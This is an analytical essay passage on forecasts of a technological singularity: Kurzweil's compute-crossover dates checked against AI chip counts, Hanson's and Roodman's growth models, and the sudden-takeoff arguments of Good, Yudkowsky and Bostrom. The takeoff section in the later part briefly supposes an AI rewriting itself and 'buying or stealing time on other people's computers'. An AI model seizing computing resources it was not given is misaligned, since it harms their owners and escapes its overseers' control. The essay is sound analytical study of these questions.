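Kurzweil's own account of technology supports the objection. In his appendix, he attributes the economy's exponential growth to the growing power of technology. In his general law of accelerating returns, as Sandberg summarises it, people devote more resources to a process as it becomes more cost-effective. Both statements imply that N depends on W, but in his equation N depends only on time. The appendix puts the resources for computing at about a trillion dollars a year but does not estimate how strongly they depend on knowledge.

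## Kurzweil's date for machine computation passing human computation, and the count today

Kurzweil's best-known dates come from a simpler calculation than his growth equations. He estimated how much computation a human brain performs, multiplied it by the number of people, and asked when machines would perform as much. The machine share here is the fraction of all the world's computation that machines perform, whatever its purpose.

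### Kurzweil's calendar

In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that ten billion human minds together perform 10^26 calculations per second, and he expected that total to stay near that level for fifty years. He thought machines performed a millionth as many, but their total was growing exponentially, and he expected it to pass the human total around 2030.

Kurzweil's date of 2030 does not follow from the 12-month doubling time for computing power that he gave in the same talk. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, which at that rate would have put the crossover in 2021. A crossover in 2030 requires a doubling time of 17 or 18 months. He did not explain the difference.

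Kurzweil used a second, much slower doubling for technology as a whole. He said its rate of progress doubled every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. That figure matches the sum 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460, which treats each decade as if it ran at its final pace throughout. If the pace instead doubles continuously, the total is about 14,800 years.

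Kurzweil explained his estimate for the brain a year later, in an exchange with the transhumanist philosopher Max More. As More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, record, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16. He then read the following dates off his fitted curve for the price of computing:

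| Computing power | Price | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | One cent | 2037 |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains | One cent | 2059 |

In 2005 Kurzweil halved the estimate to 10^16 and kept the first three dates, since a factor of two moves them by less than a year.

Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, dated the Singularity to 2045 rather than to the crossover because the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The billion probably comes from his estimate that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Once $1,000 buys as much computation as all human brains perform, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much. His price curve reaches that point in 2049. To reach the billionfold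 figure by 2045, the world would have to spend about 40 trillion dollars a year, which would take 40 years of annual growth at just under 10 per cent from one trillion.

In Kurzweil's calculation, 2045 is the year machine computation reaches a billion times human computation, a threshold he chose. Nothing in the calculation becomes infinite that year, and a threshold of a million would have made the date about seven years earlier.

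The price of computing has since fallen much more slowly than on Kurzweil's curve. He expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing, 10^16 operations per second, in 2023. The standard AI chip of that year, Nvidia's H100, cost about $25,000, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. It performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision (8-bit) operations per second, or 8 × 10^13 per $1,000, which is about 125 times less than Kurzweil expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI chips have historically provided about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10^16 operations per second around 2041.

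### A surge or a sudden shift

In the exchange with Kurzweil, More described Vinge's idea of the Singularity as an accelerating rise in machine intelligence "culminating in a sudden shift to super intelligence". He distinguished three meanings of the word. The first is a wall, or prediction horizon, beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future. The second, which he associated with Moravec, is that superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves people behind. The third is a surge, in which change becomes extremely fast by historical standards but never comes close to infinitely fast. More expected a surge, and his best guess for its date was the middle of the century, not before 2020 and probably not after 2100.

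Kurzweil's timeline also describes a surge. Machine computation keeps doubling at the same pace before and after it passes human computation. Kurzweil associated the wall with equations that reach infinity and the surge with exponential growth, and he admitted that the difference in assumptions between them is rather subtle.

An exponential grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no point where growth suddenly takes off. Kurzweil also said that an exponential starts slowly and then explodes once it passes the "knee of the curve", but the position of that apparent bend depends on the graph's scale. A person living through a steady exponential could therefore place the explosion in almost any decade.

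More disagreed with Kurzweil mainly about how fast society would respond. Kurzweil argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the trends in technology. More replied that the curve might describe the invention of new technology well but not its use. Businesses had owned computers for decades before productivity rose noticeably in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. He thought such obstacles might delay the transition by 2 years or by 20, and he had no way to model them.

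### The formula and the latest count

Let H be the human total, M the machine total today and D the doubling time in years. After t years, machines perform M × 2^(t/D). They match people when this equals H, which gives

years to crossover = D × log₂(H/M)

Because of the logarithm, even a large error in H or M moves the date only moderately. If M is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling time. An error in D is more serious because it scales the whole wait.

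Epoch AI has made the most complete public estimate of M. Its database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers the largest designers of AI chips and converts their products into H100 equivalents (H100e) by comparing peak 8-bit operations per second. The quarterly figures add up to about 12.6 million H100e by mid-2025. Jason Li of Epoch found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the next year, which is equivalent to doubling every 8.7 months. That makes about 33 million H100e by mid-2026, or 6.5 × 10^22 operations per second.

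With 8 billion people and Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 per brain, the human total is 8 × 10^25. Machine computation would have to grow by a factor of about 1,200, or 10.3 doublings, to match it. At 8.7 months per doubling, that would take 7.4 years, putting the crossover in late 2033.

This is only a few years later than Kurzweil's date, but the agreement is largely luck. Under his 2001 schedule, machines should have reached about a fifth of the human total by mid-2026, but the count of AI chips puts them at less than a thousandth. The dates are close because AI computing now doubles twice as fast as his date required. The comparison is a little unfair to him because he counted all computers, while Epoch leaves out phones, laptops and ordinary servers.

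Other uncertainties in M barely change the crossover date. Epoch's count includes delivered chips that are not yet installed. At the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e had been sold and perhaps 16 million were running. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) implies a higher total. It reports that some 60 very large sites, finished or under construction, have a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed total, which would make that total 44 million. Using 44 million instead of 33 million makes the crossover less than four months earlier.

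### How much computation is a brain worth?

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because programmers had written software that does a similar job. A computer needs about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec put the brain at 10^14 instructions per second. The estimate uses a real comparison of performance, but only for one small, specialised piece of tissue, and it assumes that the rest of the brain computes as much for its size as the retina does.

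Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with special-purpose chips equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, or 1/30 of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took this as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the computing power, a third might have seemed just as plausible.

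Kurzweil's method of counting connections gives widely different answers depending on what each connection is assumed to do. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined this and other methods in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and 1 to 100 operations per signal. The low values multiply to 10^13 operations per second and the high values to 10^17. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed. Kurzweil's number of connections is the same as Carlsmith's low value, but he assumed that each one calculates 200 times a second.

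A faithful copy of the brain might need far more. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil used 10^16 only for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. To simulate the important details of every neuron and connection, he allowed 1,000 calculations per event at a connection, which raised the total to 10^19.

The table applies the same count of machines and the same doubling time to these estimates.

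| Operations per second per brain | Brains matched by AI chips in mid-2026 | Doublings to crossover | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 650 million | 3.6 | Early 2029 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 65 million | 6.9 | Mid-2031 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 6.5 million | 10.3 | Late 2033 |
| 10^19 (Kurzweil, detailed simulation) | 6,500 | 20.2 | Early 2041 |

Each hundredfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power delays the crossover by 6.6 doublings, or just under five years at the current pace. Machines already account for 7.5 per cent of the world's computation under Moravec's estimate, but less than a tenth of one per cent under Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16.

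All these figures measure how much computing power a machine needs to do what a brain does. Moravec pointed out that the result is very different when people have to do what a computer does. A person imitating a computer step by step performs less than one instruction per second, so all 8 billion people together would perform fewer than 8 billion per second, which a single ordinary computer exceeds. Any date for the crossover therefore depends on taking human tasks as the standard.

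### Everyone alive or ten thousand researchers?

Kurzweil compared machines with the whole human race, most of whom do no research. For an intelligence explosion, the more relevant comparison may be with the people who improve machines. Replacing 8 billion people with Solomonoff's ten thousand human-level researchers divides H by 800,000, which makes the crossover 19.6 doublings earlier, or about 14 years at the current pace. This factor is larger than the factor of 100,000 between Moravec's 10^14 and Kurzweil's 10^19.

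If each brain performs 10^16 operations per second, ten thousand researchers have the computing power of about 50,000 H100e. According to Epoch's sales figures, Nvidia sold more than that in the second quarter of 2022 alone, as older A100 chips. By this measure, machine computation passed the researchers' by 2022 at the latest. Even at 10^19 operations per second per brain, it would do so around the end of 2026.

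But if H counts only researchers, M should count only machines that do research, and most machines don't. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for five leading AI developers that add up to 6.1 million H100e in December 2025, less than a third of the 20 million sold by then. The rest probably includes chips used by smaller AI companies, by image and video generators, and by the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media users.

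Even the leading developers use much of their computing power to serve customers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e and split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between products and research. At Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second per brain, the research half equals about 170,000 brains, or 17 times Solomonoff's whole research community. But OpenAI did not gain 170,000 researchers, because people still did most of the research and used the chips as equipment. In 2024, the last year for which Epoch gives a breakdown, most of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other development work, and the rest into final training runs.

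More importantly, a computer as powerful as a brain can't match a human mind without the right software. Kurzweil accepted this in 2001, when he said that without it "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, with effective models of every region by the mid-2020s. AI developers instead trained large neural networks on text and other data. These networks may need more computation than a brain for some tasks and less for others. Estimates of the brain's computing power are therefore a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, and More was right to doubt that hardware as powerful as a brain would immediately bring superhuman intelligence.

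### Will the doubling time hold?

Growth in AI computing has slowed since 2023. Epoch's earlier trend, fitted to sales from 2022 to 2025, had a doubling time of 7 months. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, later found that sales since the start of 2024 had grown about 2.5-fold a year. The estimates differ mainly because Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and then grew about 70 per cent a year. With 10.3 doublings to go, a doubling time of 9 months instead of 7 delays the crossover by less than two years.

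Chips are clearly in short supply, but the shortage has not yet stopped the growth. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write, seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. At the same time, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e of computing power in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

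The doubling time also depends on what counts as computing power. Peak operations grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, but Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, doubling about every 5.5 months. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index behind the 4.6-fold figure estimates how many agents' requests a chip can handle at once, which depends heavily on its memory and connections to other chips. In a test with a real AI model, one of Nvidia's newest chips handled only half of what the index predicted. Epoch also expects this growth to slow, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot grow faster than the capacity added by new sales for long.

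Electricity is a more serious obstacle to the crossover. According to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, which summarises Stanford University's AI Index, AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, when the world had some 17 million H100e. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each run on 160 gigawatts. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over two years while its electrical capacity grew a little over ninefold, so each watt supported about a third more computing every year. The table assumes that this improvement continues everywhere and compares the power needed with world electricity generation, which averages about 3.5 terawatts (3,500 gigawatts). The last column shows when the crossover would come if spending on chips had stopped growing in mid-2026 but chips still became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year.

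| Operations per second per brain | Power needed at crossover on the current trend | Crossover with flat spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.3 terawatts | Late 2031 |
| 10^15 | 1.4 terawatts | Around the start of 2040 |
| 10^16 | 7 terawatts | Late 2048 |

Machines could pass total human computation using less than a tenth of the world's present electricity if Moravec's estimate is right, but they would need twice as much as the world generates if Kurzweil's is. On Kurzweil's estimate, a crossover in 2033 would require either that efficiency improve far faster or that an unprecedented number of new power stations be built.

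Funding would also reach its limit at about the same point. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of a trillion dollars in 2026, almost one per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 per cent a year, and it now takes up most of their operating profits. If total spending grew at that pace until late 2033, it would rise about 50-fold, to roughly half of today's world output. Epoch argues that such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Anyone who extends today's doubling time to 2033 therefore assumes that machines will have transformed economic growth before machine computation passes human computation.

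## Hanson's model of machines replacing human labour

Computing power replaces people only when somebody finds it worth buying to do their work. The economist Robin Hanson built a growth model around that decision in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He had announced its first version as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The model's machines do ordinary jobs rather than research, and the machine share is the fraction of the economy's jobs that they do.

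### When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

Hanson starts from a standard equation for world output, Y:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

L is labour, M is computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. The exponents measure how much each input affects output. If α = 0.25, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. Ordinary computers complement people by making every worker more productive, so wages rise as computers get cheaper. A machine that can replace a person adds to L instead, so L becomes H + U, where H is people and U is machine workers.

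Nobody builds machine workers while they cost more than people. In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, so a computer loses value at about 35 per cent a year, and its owner has to earn back that loss plus interest. At 5 per cent interest, a machine worker that costs $100,000 pays for itself only if it replaces about $40,000 a year in wages. Once the price has fallen that far, investors build machine workers in large numbers, and competition makes human wages fall with machine prices, halving every two years. People could still get richer if they kept a constant share of the world's capital, and wages could keep rising if customers wanted some services only from humans.

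In this simplest version, machines become competitive at every human job at the same time. Hanson also worked out a gradual version, in which the human advantage over computers varies by job and machines replace people first in the jobs where it is smallest. Suppose the advantage is three times as large for a job at the 75th percentile as for one at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, the share of jobs done by machines rises from 25 to 75 per cent in four years. His equations imply that output per person more than doubles over that period, while wages fall by a quarter.

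### Ten times faster, but still exponential

Let g_A and g_H be the growth rates of technology and population, and c the rate at which computer prices fall. Without machine workers, the economy settles into steady growth at the rate

g = (g_A + αg_H + γc)/(1 − β − γ)

Machine workers take over labour's exponent, α. Population growth drops out, and the rate becomes

g = (g_A + (α + γ)c)/(1 − α − β − γ)

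Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, with technology improving by 1 per cent a year and population growing by 1.5 per cent. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year and the second 45 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the numerator, which rises fivefold because machine workers, whose cost falls by 35 per cent a year, replace a slowly growing human population. The denominator roughly halves because people can now reinvest output in more workers as well as more factories and computers. The number of machine workers doubles about every ten months.

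| Version of the model | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machine workers can do every job | 18 months |
| People keep a fifth of labour's exponent | 27 months |
| Machines do every job, and all three exponents are 20% larger | Under 6 months |

The result also depends on the price of computing. Epoch AI's slower figure for AI chips is 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year. With that figure, the second formula gives growth of about 35 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years.

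Growth stays exponential in all these versions because technology improves on a fixed schedule, however large the economy becomes. In Solomonoff's model, by contrast, machine researchers cut the cost of computing and so speed up their own multiplication. Hanson also assumes diminishing returns. His three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling labour, computers and other capital together raises output by only about 70 per cent. If the exponents added up to 1, the denominator of the second formula would be zero and there would be no steady growth rate. In that case, with a fixed share of output reinvested, growth would be double-exponential because each year's cheaper computers would raise the growth rate, but output would still be finite at every date.

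A singularity becomes possible only when technology speeds up with the economy. Hanson tried a version with "learning by doing", in which technology improves with total past production and computers get cheaper as people use more of them. He set the strength of both effects so that the equations reproduced the 16-year doubling time. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, which shifts less than 4 per cent of it to machines, then cuts the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth disappears and the growth rate rises without end. If machines do everything and people invest a fixed share of output, the equations reach a singularity, with a feedback exponent p of about 1.4.

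The tipping point comes so early because Hanson's learning effect for computers is very strong. Each doubling of their cumulative use cuts their price by 46 per cent. He attributed the whole fall in computer prices to experience in using them, which is only one possible explanation. He regarded this version as a demonstration and kept the fixed schedule for his main results, to avoid the suspicion that a peculiar feature of the model had produced them.

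The form of the production equation is harder to defend as conservative, because enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. A tenfold increase in labour raises output by about 78 per cent, however little there is of everything else. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If some essential task still needed people and nothing could substitute for it, output could not outgrow that task for long. The third row of the table keeps a fifth of labour's exponent for people, but it does not test this possibility, because machines can still compensate for the scarce human work.

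### Three exponential eras

Growth of 45 per cent a year has no precedent, but Hanson thought history gave a reason not to dismiss it. In a companion paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. His preferred curve combines three exponentials:

| Era | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Growth in world output |
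|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 590-fold |

The average error of this curve is 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's curve has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three, so some of the better fit comes from the extra adjustable numbers.

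Industry gets a late date in Hanson's model because he let each new era either displace the old one abruptly or blend with it. Farming fits best as an abrupt change, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry blends in slowly, so output was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote. His curve implies that growth should have reached about 5.5 per cent a year by 2020, but world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, an average of 3.7 per cent a year.

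Hanson also used the eras to forecast the next one. Each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and if the next era does the same, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. The timing is much less certain. If the industrial era brought only as much growth as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson checked his method by fitting the same curve to data up to 1900. The fit got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right but put the transition 40 years too late. In a later version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. He later used the pattern in his debate with Yudkowsky about sudden takeoffs.

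A sequence of exponentials can also lead to a singularity. If each era lasts for about eight doublings, and each doubling takes a hundredth as long as in the previous era, the lengths of infinitely many future eras add up to a finite time. David Roodman made this point in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). The historical record therefore supports Hanson's exponential outcome only if the number of eras is limited.

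### Why population growth sped up, and why it stopped

The rival view is that history follows a single hyperbola. In 1960 von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to population, and in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for it. Kremer assumed that land is fixed and that people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence. Better technology then increases population but not living standards, so population grows in step with technology. If each person also has the same small chance of having a useful idea, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population, and p is 2.

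Kremer tested this against estimates going back a million years. If the relation is proportional, p − 1 equals 1. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated p − 1 at 1.03 in one regression and at 1.22 in another, whose data ended in 1960.

The population growth rate left this path soon afterwards. According to Roodman's plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, it peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved, though other estimates put the peak in 1963. The population itself stayed close to von Foerster's curve until around 1993, then fell behind it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Interia's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

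Kremer's mechanism failed because higher output stopped leading to more people. Hanson's machine workers would restore that link, because a richer economy would build more of them. But his main model lacks Kremer's other link, from more workers to faster innovation. An economy with both links would have the same feedback loop that produced the hyperbola, and its workers would multiply far faster than people ever did.

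### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman returned to the hyperbola with better statistics. His equation for the growth rate of world output, y, is roughly

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where s sets the pace, δ allows for decay, and B equals p − 1. Earlier models mostly drew a smooth curve and treated history's departures from it as errors. In Roodman's, a plague or an early invention changes the level of output and so affects all later growth. He could therefore calculate a probability for each observation, given the previous one.

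For the period from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so p is about 1.55 and each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last. His median date for the singularity is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. He estimated the chance of avoiding a singularity at about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that random shocks would make one possible rather than certain.

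That tiny number holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman's tests show where it fails. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its forecasts with what followed. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicted. The date of 2047 depends on ignoring that slowdown. Without the random shocks, the time left on a hyperbola is 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and the current growth rate, so reaching infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, would require growth of about 6.5 per cent in 2019. At the actual average of 3.7 per cent, the date moves to around 2069.

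Income per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which also looks more like an exponential than a hyperbola. Roodman answers that economists can explain acceleration more easily than steady growth. In standard models, growth is steady only if some important input, usually technology, grows at a rate fixed outside the model, as it does in Hanson's. If output feeds back into every input, the economy almost always explodes or decays. It can explode even if new ideas become harder to find, a difficulty that is central to later research-based models.

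Roodman interprets the infinity as a sign of instability. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic growth depletes, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another great acceleration, but his data contain no period in which machines did most of the work.

### What the ancient figures can support

Ben Garfinkel challenged the whole approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He found very little evidence that growth had followed a hyperbola before the Industrial Revolution, and he thought a one-off increase in growth fitted at least as well. He argued that most of the premodern figures are extremely unreliable. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC onwards from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published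 estimates rarely differ from one another by more than about 30 per cent, but this is weak confirmation because their authors copied and adjusted earlier estimates.

The figures for output are even less reliable. Roodman's preferred series has 36 observations, and the first two are 5,000 years apart. He estimated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying a population of four million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. He also filled gaps in the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population, so his output figures for most of history are based largely on population.

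Errors of this size matter most in judging whether growth sped up during the farming era, which the two models disagree about. If one estimate is twice its true value and another, 5,000 years later or earlier, is half its true value, the growth between them is wrong by two doublings. Hanson's steady farming era has only five or six doublings in that time.

Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering all the figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test shifts neighbouring figures in the same direction, so it mostly preserves the shape of the curve. It doesn't show what would happen if the errors were independent, or if growth came in steps. The data show that growth was much faster after 1800 than in ancient times, but they don't determine p, and a date calculated from p can't be more reliable than p.

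In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly argued against B = 1, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity. He also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit statistical model for judging which curve fitted better. Their views on the main point were close, though, as Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, all of which may be in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still calls the record a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit with accelerating growth.

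Another commenter described how AI might begin a new episode. An automated sector that doubled every year or two would hardly affect the total economy while it was small. When it reached a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. World output could therefore look normal until shortly before the change, even if the automated sector had been growing that fast for years.

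## Arguments for a sudden takeoff at human level

In Hanson's model, machines take over ordinary jobs as they become cheaper than workers. Yudkowsky, Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom focus on one job, designing intelligent machines, and ask what happens once a machine does it as well as people do. All three take seriously the possibility that machines would then go very quickly from human level to far beyond it.

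### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

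The last step does not follow. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is 100 points above people on some scale, and each machine can design a successor whose gain is half as large as its own. The gains are 100, 50, 25 and so on, which add up to 200. Every machine in the series designs a better one, yet none gets more than 200 points above people. The argument also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the gains from shrinking like this. The philosopher David Chalmers called one version of this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

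Even with that premise, the argument has no time scale. If each machine took ten years to design the next, few people would call the result an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects mainly to the growth assumptions, which he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has supported well enough.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013) examined the missing premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can use its thinking to develop better algorithms, make faster processors or obtain more processors, all of which let it do more thinking that it can reinvest. He called the gains from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

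His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. While k was below 1, the neutron level settled down after every adjustment. When Fermi had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches, k rose to 1.0006 and the level began doubling every two minutes. The team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, by which time the level had risen about 16,000-fold.

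Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in these terms. If k is below 1, the explosion fizzles. This would happen if linear gains in performance took exponentially more computing power. An AI that invested 1,000 units of work would gain 6.91 units, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and reinvesting those would raise the gain by less than a hundredth of a unit. If k is just above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view he roughly attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the first AI that can keep improving itself gets far ahead of everyone else.

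Yudkowsky favoured the third possibility, partly because of human evolution. Brains grew considerably on the way from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and again on the way to *Homo sapiens*, and the second step did not take ten times as long as the first. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more natural selection, the second step should have taken much longer. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also concerns what was hard for natural selection, which may differ from what is hard for engineers. And only a species whose brain kept improving could study this record, so the record may make progress look easier than it usually is.

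Yudkowsky also argued from the history of technology. People invented farming, science and computers but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make both kinds of improvement to itself, so he expected it to grow much faster than the exponential rate that people achieved. But research needs more than fast thinking. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* report the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes.

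The evidence on population gives less support to an explosion. In the fizzle scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Yudkowsky's earlier remark that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years also implies that adding minds is a poor substitute for improving them. If so, human history is a poor guide to AI, because civilisation grew by adding people rather than improving their brains. But an AI project that mostly ran more copies of the same system would face the same low returns.

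None of this evidence gives a value for k, and Yudkowsky presented the whole question as an open problem. *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff) points out that k alone would not be enough to predict the speed of growth, because it does not determine how long each round of improvement takes. The neutron level in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's explosion therefore relies on improvements that do not have to wait for a new chip factory, such as the AI rewriting its own software or buying or stealing time on other people's computers.

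### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put effort and difficulty into one formula in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, the fourth chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard a system is to improve. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that built it and the rest of the world. Bostrom's crossover is the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. The machine share here is therefore the system's own share of the work that improves it. Other machines count as part of the project or the world, so this crossover can come later than one that counts all machines.

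In Bostrom's first example, difficulty is constant and the AI does all the work. Its intelligence I then follows dI/dt = I/k, where k is now the constant difficulty. The feedback exponent p is 1, so growth is exponential. Bostrom thought the doubling time might be only seconds if the AI could improve through software alone.

His second example starts with people supplying a constant effort c and doubling the system's capacity every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential progress only if difficulty falls as 1/I. If it keeps falling like that while the AI adds its own effort, then

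dI/dt = (c + I)I

This is Moravec's 1999 equation with different letters, and the singularity again comes 18 months after the crossover, which is exactly one old doubling time. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months. Bostrom wrote that capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, but that figure is rounded down slightly too far. Capacity has grown about 260-fold at 17.9 months, and it reaches a thousandfold 19 hours before the singularity.

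Other assumptions about difficulty give very different results. Each case in the table starts at Bostrom's crossover, with the same difficulty and pace of improvement.

| As intelligence rises, difficulty | Time to grow a thousandfold | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 18 months | Infinite after 18 months |
| Stays constant | 13 years | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | About 2,150 years | A straight line |

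Bostrom called his examples illustrations, and the historical support for falling difficulty is weak, because research effort grew along with computing power.

### Why difficulty might drop at human level

Bostrom had several reasons to think that AI might become easier to improve around human level. An otherwise finished system could be missing one key idea. Progress could also stay hidden if a system had both a specialised and a general problem-solver and always used the better one. Suppose the specialised part scores a constant 100, while the general part starts at 1 and doubles every month. The system's score stays at 100 for more than six months, then starts to double every month. Finally, the gap between a dull person and Einstein may seem wide only because people judge it from a human perspective. An AI that improved at a steady pace might cross it in a month.

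Hidden progress and the misjudged gap explain why a steady rise could take observers by surprise, but as *Superintelligence 6* points out, they do not make AI easier to improve.

Bostrom also expected an AI to be able to gain quickly from large stocks of unused text and hardware. An AI that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at computer speed could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A million dollars could buy thousands of times more hardware for a program that ran on a personal computer, though expanding one that already filled a supercomputer would cost far more.

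*Superintelligence 6* questions why developers would leave such resources unused until then. Developers already use text by training language models on a large part of the internet from the start, so a model that matches a human researcher will already have processed most of the text it will learn from.

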